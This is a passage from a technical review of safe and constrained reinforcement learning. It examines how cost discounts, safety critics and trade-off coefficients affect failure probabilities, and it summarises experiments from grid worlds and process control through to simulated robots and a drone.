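where g is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. Substituting g = 1 − c and Q_h = 1 − Q gives Q = c + (1 − c)γ_c E[Q(s′, a′)], which is the update in *Recovery RL*. Their filter replaces the task policy's action when Q_h is below 1 − δ, so it is a threshold of δ on Q and has the same limited view. At δ = 0.1 and γ_c = 0.99, it lets through a certain violation 230 steps ahead.

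In their method, the critic instead evaluates the present action on the assumption that a separate safety policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over afterward. The safety value also depends on the robot's beliefs about its task. Suppose the robot assigns a 5 percent probability to ice on the floor ahead, which would make it slide over the edge in three steps. At γ_c = 0.99, driving on has a safety value of 0.95. If a small skid raises that probability to 50 percent, the same action in the same place has a value of 0.51, and the filter blocks it.

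Li and colleagues train two safety critics and use the lower safety value, which is the more cautious of the two estimates. Goodall and Belardinelli also train two critics but use the lower predicted cost to avoid making the agent overly conservative. Neither choice provides a bound on the remaining error.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* removes the discount's influence on which states count as safe, provided that the system has no randomness. The designer first certifies a small base set of states, in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe forever. A learned backup policy then has to steer the robot into this set without entering an unsafe state. Its safe-arrival value follows the update

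Q(s, a) = b + β k Q(s′, a′),

where b is 1 in the base set and 0 elsewhere, and k is 1 only in states that are neither in the base set nor unsafe. Since a safe arrival after N steps is worth β^N, as noted earlier, and any other run is worth 0, the value is positive for exactly the same states at every discount β between 0 and 1. The discount affects only the preference for fast arrival. It also turns a threshold into an exact time limit, since the value is at least β^N only if the robot arrives within N steps.

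A neural network could not use this property reliably by itself, because at β = 0.9 a safe arrival after 200 steps has a value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the network cannot distinguish from 0. The method therefore bases its guarantee on simulation instead of the critic. At every step, it simulates the backup policy with the known dynamics and changes the task policy's action only as much as needed to keep a safe route to the base set open. A poor critic can lead to a poor backup policy, which shrinks the region the robot can work in, but the robot stays safe within that region.

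With random disturbances, the value becomes the sum of β^N × P(safe arrival at step N) over all N. The same states still have positive value at every β, but a positive value now means only that safe arrival is possible. The value is positive even for a state from which the robot arrives safely once in a million runs and falls on all the others, so the invariance to β cannot be used to judge how likely a failure is.

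A positive threshold does bound the probability of safe arrival, because β^N is at most 1 and the probability is therefore never lower than the value. A value of 0.95, for example, guarantees safe arrival with a probability of at least 95 percent. Discounting safe arrival makes the estimate cautious, whereas discounting failure understates the risk. But the set of states that pass the threshold depends on β. Even if the robot always arrives safely from a state, that state passes a threshold of 0.95 only if the trip takes at most 5 steps at β = 0.99, or 51 steps at β = 0.999.

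The ranking of states can also change with β. Suppose the robot is certain to arrive in 50 steps from one state, while from a second it arrives at the next step with probability 0.7 and otherwise falls. At β = 0.99, the values are 0.61 and 0.69, so a backup policy that maximises the value would prefer the second state despite its 30 percent risk of falling. At β = 0.999, the values are 0.95 and 0.70, and the policy would prefer the first state.

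A disturbance can also push the robot out of the base set after it arrives. If this leads to a fall with a probability of one in 10,000 per step, a robot that has arrived has a 9.5 percent chance of falling within the next 1,000 steps. The safe-arrival value leaves out this risk because the update stops at the base set.

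## Experiments in small and simple problems

A neural network's errors can hide the effect of the cost discount or the trade-off coefficient. In a small grid, a table can store each cell's reward return and risk, which removes this source of error.

### A grid with two dangerous edges

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their search for the trade-off coefficient on a 6 × 6 grid. The 11 cells along two adjoining edges are error states. One goal is right beside the corner where these edges meet, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent picks one of four directions, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three. It earns a reward of 1 for entering a goal and nothing for any other move, and the reward discount is γ_r = 0.9. The risk is not discounted and may not exceed 0.13 from any of the 25 cells outside the error region.

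In this grid, the policy with the lowest risk had a mean value of 0.442, only 4 percent below the highest value any policy reached, 0.46. It had 11 unsafe cells, which are the error states themselves, so it met the limit everywhere else. The policy with the highest value had two more unsafe cells, both next to a dangerous edge and three moves from the nearer goal.

The search raised the weight on reward, ξ, from 0 and stopped at 0.64, with 11 unsafe cells. This corresponds to a trade-off coefficient of λ = 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Since no run earns more than 1, the bound based on the reward at stake allows a risk up to 0.64 above the lowest achievable, but the actual risk stayed within 0.13. In a similar grid with a three-cell cliff, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) added failure penalties to approximate a hard constraint and concluded that the penalties control the probability of failure.

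Geibel and Wysotzki then repeated the search with the risk discounted at 0.9 and obtained the same policy. This shows that a discount well below 1 can be harmless when failures happen early. No cell is more than four moves from the nearer goal, and a failure at step 4 still has 66 percent of its full weight. Comparing policies is also a coarse test, because a small change in the objective often leaves the best action in every cell unchanged.

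The experiment does not show that a limit on the discounted risk would have worked, because the search still used the true risk to decide when to stop. The grid also has no slow hazard like the gallery with the loose floor. The experiment also provides little evidence about the oscillation that Geibel and Wysotzki expected with unequal discounts. They attribute the stable result to a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, which would eventually stop even an oscillating policy from changing.

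*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared discounted estimates of the probability of reaching the goal safely with the true probability in Frozen-Lake, a standard grid task in which the agent crosses slippery ice with holes. A fixed discount made the estimates too conservative, as with the discounted safe-arrival value. A correction factor made them substantially less conservative and better calibrated.

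### A tank with random inflow

Geibel and Wysotzki's second task has continuous states, so they needed neural networks, but a run lasts only 16 steps and takes little compute to simulate. The controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, and the controller's penalty at each step is the squared deviation from this value. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Neither the reward nor the risk is discounted, and the first violation ends the run, so a limit on the risk is exactly a chance constraint.

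The inflow averages 1.8 at first, falls to 0.2 and rises again towards the end. If the controller held the outflow at 0.8, an average inflow would lift the level to 0.74 after four steps. Random variation would push it over the upper limit at that step in about 30 percent of runs. Yet this policy has the best possible return, 0, on every run, so a method that measures risk by variation in the return cannot detect the danger. Geibel and Wysotzki tested one such method and found that its risk setting made no difference to the result.

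They compared their method with a 2002 analytical method by Pu Li and others, which assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows, and fixes all 16 outflows in advance. The table gives the total squared deviation, where lower is better. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, with each resulting controller tested on 1,000 runs.

| Controller | What it observes during a run | Deviation at 20% permitted risk | Deviation at 10% permitted risk |
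|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical plan | Nothing | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned plan | Nothing | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller | Time and tank level | 0.0076 | 0.020 |

The fair comparison is between the two plans. The learned plan was 15 percent better than the other at the looser limit and 29 percent worse at the stricter one. The controller that observes the level beat both, largely because it can react. Observation also kept the deviation from growing as much when the permitted risk was halved. It grew by a factor of 2.6 for this controller and 6 for the learned plan.

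These results have some statistical uncertainty, because an estimate from 1,000 runs can easily be off by two percentage points if the true risk is 10 percent. The estimated risk also fluctuated from one weight ξ to the next, so Geibel and Wysotzki chose the weight with the best return among those whose estimated risk was within the limit. This favours weights whose risk the algorithm happened to underestimate. The paper does not list the measured violation rates next to the deviations, so part of the advantage could come from policies slightly over the limit.

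In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, but the controller could still adjust only the outflow. The lowest risk it achieved was 6.2 percent, so no choice of coefficient would have brought its risk down to 5 percent. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest giving the controller more information, such as the inflow rates.

### Five obstacles, five multipliers

Paternain and colleagues tested their method on an agent that crosses a 10 × 10 square to a goal near one corner. The square contains five obstacles, each with its own constraint and multiplier. The safe set for each constraint is everything outside that obstacle, and the required probability of staying in it is 0.999. Reward and cost share a discount of 0.95, and the reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal.

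After 40,000 training iterations, the multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle of the square, to 2.835, for a rectangular one close to the goal. The size of a multiplier reflected how much its obstacle reduced the reward. When Paternain and colleagues removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent, the reward improved most without the rectangle and least without the round obstacle.

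Other agents were trained with a single fixed coefficient for all obstacles. With a coefficient of 1.128, the agent missed the required safety level. With 2.835, about 2.5 times as large, it was too cautious and earned less reward than the agent with adapted multipliers.

The bound based on the reward at stake would not have helped a designer find this range. With these rewards, the return can vary by up to about 2,900, so guaranteeing a failure probability of 0.001 would require a coefficient of 2.9 million, and accounting for the horizon would raise it further. The bound covers cases where failing earns the agent all of this reward, whereas here the agent only had to make a detour to avoid failure.

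Paternain and colleagues evaluated the policy 500 times after every 4,000 iterations. The mean safety for all five obstacles reached the required level after about 10,000 iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. But if each evaluation is one run that counts as safe or unsafe, 500 runs are too few to confirm a safety level of 0.999. An agent that hits an obstacle on one run in 200, five times the permitted rate, would have an 8 percent chance of completing all 500 without a collision. Confirming the level with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a collision.

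It is also unclear which guarantee the experiment tests. The theorems require a tightened constraint, but Paternain and colleagues do not report how much they tightened it. Without tightening, a required safety level of 0.999 permits a J_c of 0.02, which is twenty times the permitted failure probability even before accounting for the horizon. In that case, the theorem would not explain the observed safety, which would be due to this particular task.

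### A controller that used a quarter of its budget

Engineers who know a system's dynamics can use them directly to plan. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018) limit the discounted sum of violation probabilities, which is the same quantity as J_c. Their example is a linear system with two state variables and normally distributed disturbances. A weighted sum of the two variables, here called y, must stay between −1 and 1.

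The discount was 0.9 and the budget 3.5, out of a maximum of 10. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 steps, the measured sum was 0.83, less than a quarter of the budget. Yan, Goulart and Cannon attribute the gap to Chebyshev's inequality, which they use because it holds for any distribution of the disturbances. Under this inequality, the probability that y is at least 1 in absolute value is at most the expected value of y². If y is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, this bound is 0.25, while the true probability is 0.046. The controller limits the discounted sum of these bounds, so values of y that are large but permitted also count towards the budget.

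A follow-up, *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), gives a fuller explanation. It controls a pair of coupled tanks with the same discount and a budget of 1.5. With a fixed feedback rule, the measured sum was 0.45. Two methods that adjust the rule during operation raised it to 0.91 and 0.77, and the average operating cost fell from 640 to 8 and 96. Besides Chebyshev's inequality, the paper names three possible reasons for the remaining gap:

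- The controller tightens the constraint to make sure that it can always find a plan.
- The budget is only an upper limit, and a good solution may not need all of it.
- The adjustment methods minimise upper bounds on the predicted cost, which may limit how far they raise the number of violations.

The second reason matters for judging any controller that stays under budget, because unused budget is not proof of excessive caution. In a separate comparison, an older method used 1.30 of the 1.5 budget but had a higher operating cost than the better of the two new methods, which used 0.71.

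It also doesn't mean that a violation is unlikely. In the 2018 example, each new disturbance alone moves y with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Even if the controller could aim y at exactly 0 every time, y would have about a 0.5 percent chance of leaving the permitted range at each step. Any controller therefore has at least a 39 percent chance of one or more violations within 100 steps.

### The price of safety for a ship

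Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, calculate failure probabilities without a discount or a horizon. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state, which it can never leave. The agent receives 1 for every step in a safe state, and the objective is the long-run average of these rewards instead of their sum. The average is 1 on a run that never fails. If a run fails at step 500, its average over N steps is 500/N, which goes to 0 as N grows. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of staying safe forever.

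For a finite model with known transition probabilities, a linear program finds the highest probability of reaching the goal at any required safety level. Omidi and colleagues apply this to a ship that must reach a port in a windy river without touching the banks or an island. The ship can also anchor in shallow water, where it stays safe forever but never reaches the port.

| Required safety | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Hits the island or a bank |
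|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |

At the strictest level, the ship meets the requirement mostly by abandoning the voyage, like the delivery robot that stays in its office. The table shows the best that any policy can do in this model, so the cause here is not a badly chosen coefficient or discount.

The best policy may have to change its behaviour during a run. The program's solution uses two stationary policies and switches from one to the other at a random time. At a required safety of 0.932, this switching policy reaches the port with probability 0.160, while a stationary policy built from the same solution reaches it with probability 0.138. Across the 12 levels tested, the difference ranged from zero to about 0.05, but Omidi and colleagues construct examples in which it is arbitrarily close to 1. A search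 restricted to stationary policies, like Geibel and Wysotzki's, can therefore look more cautious than it needs to be to meet the safety requirement.

### Discounting the smallest safety margin

Omidi and colleagues also use the exact calculation to check a discounted method. The always-safe set contains every state from which some policy can stay safe with probability 1. The discounted approximation comes from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. It does not add up costs. It looks for the smallest safety margin along a path, meaning the distance to the unsafe region, which is negative inside that region. With l_t for the margin at step t, L for the largest margin the method counts, and γ for the discount per step, the value of a path is

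Z = L + min over t of γ^t (l_t − L).

Without a discount, Z is the smallest margin along a path, and a state is safe if the best path from it has a positive Z. Akametalu and colleagues subtract L from the margin before discounting, so that the discounted term is never positive. Discounting then always makes a later danger look less severe.

Suppose L is 1 metre and a robot keeps this full margin except at one step, when it is 10 centimetres inside the unsafe region. At γ = 0.99, Z is −0.05 if that step is step 5 and +0.10 if it is step 20. The method would therefore classify the second path as safe. A path that is never unsafe, but whose margin shrinks to 10 centimetres at step 0, also has a Z of 0.10, so Z alone is not enough to distinguish these two paths.

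Akametalu and colleagues therefore give a second, more cautious test. If the smallest margin always occurs by step T, every state with Z above L(1 − γ^T) is safe. For T = 20 the threshold is 0.18, which correctly rejects the late intrusion but also rejects the harmless path. As with a cost budget, the designer needs to know how late the danger can come. In their experiment on a simple moving mass with limited acceleration, the set from the first test contained the true safe set, and the set from the second lay inside it. Both were closer to the true set at a discount rate of 0.1 than at 0.2.

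Omidi and colleagues repeat the comparison with random disturbances, using an inverted pendulum that must stay within 0.3 radians of upright and below a speed limit. The time step is 0.1 seconds.

| Discount rate per second | Discount per step | Approximation compared with the always-safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Closest match |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | Extends slightly beyond it |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | Extends slightly beyond it |
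| 0.3 | 0.970 | Extends further beyond it |

The error is in the dangerous direction, because in the model every extra state has a positive probability of failure under all policies. Omidi and colleagues plot the sets but do not report the size of the error. An extra state might have a failure probability of one in a million or close to 1. The result also does not carry over numerically to J_c, because a discounted margin depends on how far the pendulum goes into the unsafe region, while a cost of 0 or 1 does not.

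Even the reference set is exact only for the model. Omidi and colleagues estimated the effect of each action in each state from 100 random disturbances. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of being missed in such a sample. So some states that are always safe in the model may carry a small risk in the continuous system, and the paper limits its guarantees accordingly.

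The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 201 grid points for each of the pendulum's two variables and 81 actions, the model has 3.3 million combinations of state and action. An equally fine grid for four variables would have 1.6 billion states before counting actions. For a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, the designer can only estimate the failure probability from test runs, and the estimate then reflects training errors as well as the effects of the discount and the coefficient.

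## Experiments with neural-network agents and robots

For a robot with dozens of joints, researchers have to infer the effect of a setting from many training runs. Most of the experiments below use tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments. Episodes typically last 1,000 steps, and each step in a forbidden zone or above a speed limit has a cost of 1.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

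Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight of these tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In four tasks the agent steers a simple robot around a plane, and in the other four it runs or hops as fast as a speed limit allows. They used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. Each agent trained for 35 million steps, with ten random seeds per setting and both discounts at 0.99. The results are averages over the last 5 percent of training.

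Raising the coefficient λ lowered both return and cost, except over small ranges of λ in two tasks, where return rose slightly. The coefficient needed for a given cost varied widely. For an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, it was 0.73 in an object-pushing task and 4.33 in a button-pressing task. Across all the cost limits tested, it ranged from 0.07 to 7.95.

The scale of the rewards does not explain this variation, because Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives the two equal weight in every task. Their λ therefore cannot be used directly in the earlier bounds, where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. That penalty is their λ times the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, which changes during training.

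They then compared the best fixed λ for each limit with two adaptive methods: the usual multiplier update and the PID update of Stooke and colleagues, which also responds to the current error. Each cell in the last three columns gives the return, then the average cost.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Fixed λ | Usual update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 1.07 | 43.4; 3.9 | 42.4; 9.6 | 41.3; 4.1 |
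| Circle, 25 | 0.80 | 45.2; 4.8 | 41.8; 19.9 | 46.1; 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 4.67 | 5.8; 8.5 | 6.6; 9.1 | 22.3; 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 2.31 | 23.8; 25.5 | 22.8; 25.5 | 24.7; 30.8 |
| Ant, 25 | 1.28 | −2,602; 0.5 | 3,387; 27.8 | 3,332; 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 0.61 | 4,023; 506 | 2,727; 323 | 2,204; 377 |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduces the agent's return by about three quarters in the goal task but hardly at all in the circle task. The effect also varies within a task. For the hopping robot, a lower limit reduces the return sharply when the cost is below about 25 or above about 300, but only slightly in between.

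Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the usual update kept the average cost within the limit 12 times, and the fixed coefficient and the PID update each did so nine times. The usual update exceeded the limit by at most 11 percent in the other four, while the PID update ended at almost three times the limit in the goal task. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, which changes λ by about 0.0001 times the excess cost at each update. If it updates λ once per batch of 20,000 steps, an average excess of 20 raises λ from its starting value of 1 to only 4.5 by the end of training. The goal task needs a λ of 4.67 at a limit of 10, so the PID update may have been too slow.

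A fixed coefficient was unreliable even when chosen from the sweep. For the running robot HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the average cost was 284 but the standard deviation was 428, so at least one of the ten runs must have exceeded the limit. In a preliminary test with a different learning algorithm, the relationship between λ and cost changed, so a coefficient tuned for one algorithm may not suit another.

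*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied a similar setting, α, where a higher value gives the constraint more priority. In two running tasks with a limit of 25, agents trained with α = 0.1 earned more reward but often broke the limit. α = 0.5 was best for safety, and raising it further brought little improvement.

### A humanoid and a drone

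While Spoor and colleagues measure the average cost, Mestres and colleagues measure the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the failure probability over an episode. They trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. Each task used five seeds and ten-second episodes (500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone). The humanoid fails at squatting, for example, if its base drops below 0.4 metres, and the drone fails if it comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena.

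Their method computes an ordinary PPO step and changes it only if the step would conflict with the cost constraint. In all four tasks, this led to far fewer violations than PPO alone. On squatting, they also compared it with three other approaches:

- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each policy update, was less safe and earned less reward.
- PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was less safe and earned about the same reward.
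- PPO with a fixed penalty matched the method only with a well-chosen weight, as mentioned earlier.

They plot these results as curves and do not tabulate the violation rates.

For the drone, plain PPO already had penalties for entering the safety margin and for collisions, but it still traded safety for a higher return. Larger penalties made training unstable. Mestres and colleagues point out that their method has no penalty weight and that its own parameters needed little tuning for the drone. But one of these parameters, the rate at which an update must correct a violation, is 5,000 times larger for the drone (0.1) than for the humanoid (0.00002).

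At the humanoid's setting, the theorem on safety during training gives almost no assurance. Apart from an error term, it guarantees that an initial violation of the constraint shrinks by 0.001 percent per update. Training the humanoid to squat took about 6,000 updates, so the guaranteed reduction is about 6 percent in total. The bound on the failure probability is also uninformative because it exceeds 1, at about 3 for the humanoid and, as calculated earlier, 116 for the drone. The theory therefore does not explain the low violation rates observed in simulation.

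The way the algorithm estimates costs may partly explain this. Each update uses segments of 24 or 32 steps, and the discounted cost of each step includes only later costs within the same segment. The algorithm then averages these discounted costs over all steps in all segments. If the segments cover every part of the episode evenly, an unsafe step near the end counts as much as one near the start. The constraint then approximately limits the share of unsafe steps to δ/(T + 1), the undiscounted requirement that has the exact guarantee.

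With short segments, however, the estimated gradient cannot link an action to a violation more than 24 steps later (about half a second for the humanoid and a quarter of a second for the drone). The drone's smoothed cost partly makes up for this, because it reduces the drone's credit when it is on course to pass close to an obstacle within the next half second.

Mestres and colleagues report better results for a discount below 1, but they lowered the discount and smoothed the cost together, and they give no separate results for each change. Within a 24-step segment, a discount of 0.99 only reduces the weight of the last cost to 0.79, so the finding is little evidence about the effect of discounting over a whole episode.

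### Discounted budgets and episode totals

Benchmark budgets are usually undiscounted totals, while most cost critics learn discounted returns. In the experiments of *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, one baseline converts the total with the same formula as *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. For 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 and γ_c = 0.99, the discounted budget is 2.50. In the circle tasks, this baseline repeats each action four times, so an episode has only 250 decisions and the discounted budget is 9.19.

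The table applies the budget of 2.50 to other patterns.

| Unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode | Total | Discounted cost return | Within 2.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps, spread evenly | 25 | 2.50 | Yes |
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | No |
| The last 25 steps | 25 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| The first 3 steps | 3 | 2.97 | No |
| Every step from step 367 on | 633 | 2.50 | Yes |

An agent with three unsafe steps can therefore exceed the converted budget while one with 633 stays within it. Limiting the episode total requires the undiscounted comparison described earlier.

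Lim and Yoo test both kinds of comparison. One adds up the observed costs and compares the sum with the episode limit. The other averages the critic's predictions over the visited states and compares the average with a limit on the critic's scale. Lim and Yoo train in thousands of simulated environments at once and update the policy after only ten steps in each, so few episodes finish between updates. When CPO, the method from the squatting comparison, reused the cost of the most recently finished episodes, its average cost was 55 with a simple robot and 66 with a car, against a limit of 25. Lim and Yoo therefore start the environments at different points in the episode, so that every batch covers all 1,000 steps.

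The average over visited states has a different bias from J_c, because it gives late unsafe steps their full weight but understates those at the very start. If step j is unsafe, it adds its own cost of 1 and raises the predicted cost of all the steps before it by 0.99, 0.99² and so on. These contributions add up to (1 − γ_c^(j+1))/(1 − γ_c), which is close to 100 for a late step but only 10.5 at step 10.

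Both estimates left the average cost slightly over the limit until Lim and Yoo added a safety margin, mainly to cover sampling error. The table shows the effect for the simple robot, with eight seeds, when the estimate uses observed costs.

| Parallel environments | Reward and cost without margin | Reward and cost with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.6; 27.1 | 7.6; 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 21.2; 27.0 | 18.8; 21.2 |
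| 32,000 | 23.8; 25.1 | 23.4; 23.1 |

With 2,000 environments, the margin reduced the agent's reward by almost half. With 32,000, it reduced the reward by less than 2 percent, because more data made the estimate more precise. Some of the caution in constrained training therefore comes from imprecise estimates, and more data can reduce it without loosening the limit. With the critic's predictions, the average cost sometimes stayed above 25 even with the margin, which does not account for the critic's errors.

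*AutoCost* (2023) tested even stricter budgets, below zero. CPO came close to zero violations at a budget of −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but it lost much of its reward. When a policy exceeds its budget by too much, CPO ignores reward and updates the policy only to reduce cost, and a negative budget keeps it in this mode. For PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, a negative budget had the same effect as a budget of zero.

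### Changing the critic and its discount

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* presents RADPO, a method that trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a first unsafe step, with γ_c = 0.9. At every step, RADPO multiplies the estimate for the next state by λ and a fixed scale factor, then subtracts the result from the reward. It adjusts λ according to the undiscounted cost of recent episodes, with a limit of 25. The ablation replaced the safety critic with an ordinary discounted cost critic.

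A cost critic gives larger values because it counts repeated unsafe steps, so the ablation lowered the scale factor until the average penalty was the same. The reduction was by a factor of 5 in two navigation tasks and 5.9 in a running task. The two critics would agree if unsafe steps were always isolated, so these steps must often have come in long stretches.

- With a car that drives to a series of goals, RADPO ended with costs close to the limit. The version with the cost critic earned less and had more violations.
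- With a simple robot that drives in circles, the two versions earned similar returns, but RADPO had fewer violations late in training.
- With the running robot HalfCheetah, RADPO had the lowest cost but gave up some return.

The safety critic therefore had a clear advantage only in the first task, where the car can avoid hazards if it turns in time. For the running robot, slowing down reduces both cost and reward, so the lower cost may only reflect a different trade-off between the two.

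Another version subtracted only the actual cost at each step. This is the ordinary weighted sum of reward and cost, with the reward discount of 0.99 applied to both. In the car task, it earned more reward than RADPO but consistently exceeded the limit.

Published tests that vary only the cost discount, γ_c, appear to be rare. Spoor and colleagues, Mestres and colleagues, and Lim and Yoo report their main results with γ_c = 0.99. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* tests several values, and higher ones made the agent more cautious, especially in the running task. It shows these results as curves, without a table.

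Even this test does not isolate how far ahead the critic looks. RADPO applies its penalty at every step on the way to danger, and the reward critic adds these penalties up. For a single unsafe step u steps ahead, the accumulated penalty is proportional to

γ_r^(u−1) [1 + γ_c/γ_r + … + (γ_c/γ_r)^(u−1)].

With γ_r = 0.99, the penalty for a danger u = 100 steps ahead is 4.1 at γ_c = 0.9 and 9.0 at γ_c = 0.95. For a danger one step ahead, it is 1 in both cases. A higher γ_c makes the penalty larger as well as earlier, and either change could make the agent more cautious. The paper describes matching the size of the penalty when swapping the critics but not when varying the discount.

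A controlled test would keep the task, the learning algorithm, the reward discount and the amount of training the same. A fixed discounted budget becomes stricter as γ_c rises, and a converted budget assumes a particular timing of the danger, so the test could instead sweep λ separately at each cost discount and compare the rewards of agents with the same undiscounted failure probability. It should include tasks with early dangers and tasks with late ones, and record when each agent first fails. If the discount matters as the theory predicts, agents with a low γ_c will do worse mainly on the tasks with late dangers. With the sweep used by Spoor and colleagues (25 coefficients with ten seeds each, at about 23 processor-core hours per run), testing four discounts would take about 23,000 core hours for a single task.

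Older work on safety critics compared thresholds or whole methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the permitted failure probability χ in simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with four seeds. A stricter χ reduced failures in every task but slowed learning, and failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Because χ sets both the critic's threshold and the limit for the multiplier, the test does not show which one mattered. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their recovery policy with five other methods. By their measure, it traded successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. This supports having a separate recovery policy but does not show how the outcome depends on the discount or the threshold.

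### Evidence about rare failures

As in the earlier examples, an average cost is compatible with a wide range of failure probabilities. At a limit of 25 and with a fixed λ, the four-legged Ant robot had an average cost of 0.52 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, 52 percent of them could contain one unsafe step each, or 0.05 percent could be unsafe from start to finish. The last 5 percent of each training run contains 1.75 million steps, or about 1,750 such episodes. Reporting the share of these episodes with any unsafe step would have narrowed the range considerably.

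Even a count of failed episodes is a poor measure of rare failures if the sample is small. If an agent fails in each episode with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability after n episodes without a failure is about 3/n. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* tests its agents on 20 episodes at each checkpoint. If none of the 20 fails, the upper limit is still 14 percent. After a single failure in a large number of episodes, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

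To show that a failure probability is at most 5 percent, a designer needs 59 episodes in a row without a failure. For 0.1 percent, the figure in Paternain and colleagues' experiment with five obstacles, the designer needs about 3,000. Simulation can easily provide this many, since Mestres and colleagues run thousands of environments in parallel. They also report that their drone avoided obstacles and stayed in the arena in real flights, but they don't say how many flights it made. At ten seconds each, 59 flights would take about ten minutes, and 3,000 would take more than eight hours.

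These limits apply to one trained policy under the test conditions. They don't cover the chance that another training run with the same settings produces a less safe policy. That chance has a separate limit, which counts each seed as one trial. If five seeds all produce safe policies, up to 45 percent of further training runs could still produce an unsafe one. If ten seeds all produce safe policies, the limit is 26 percent.
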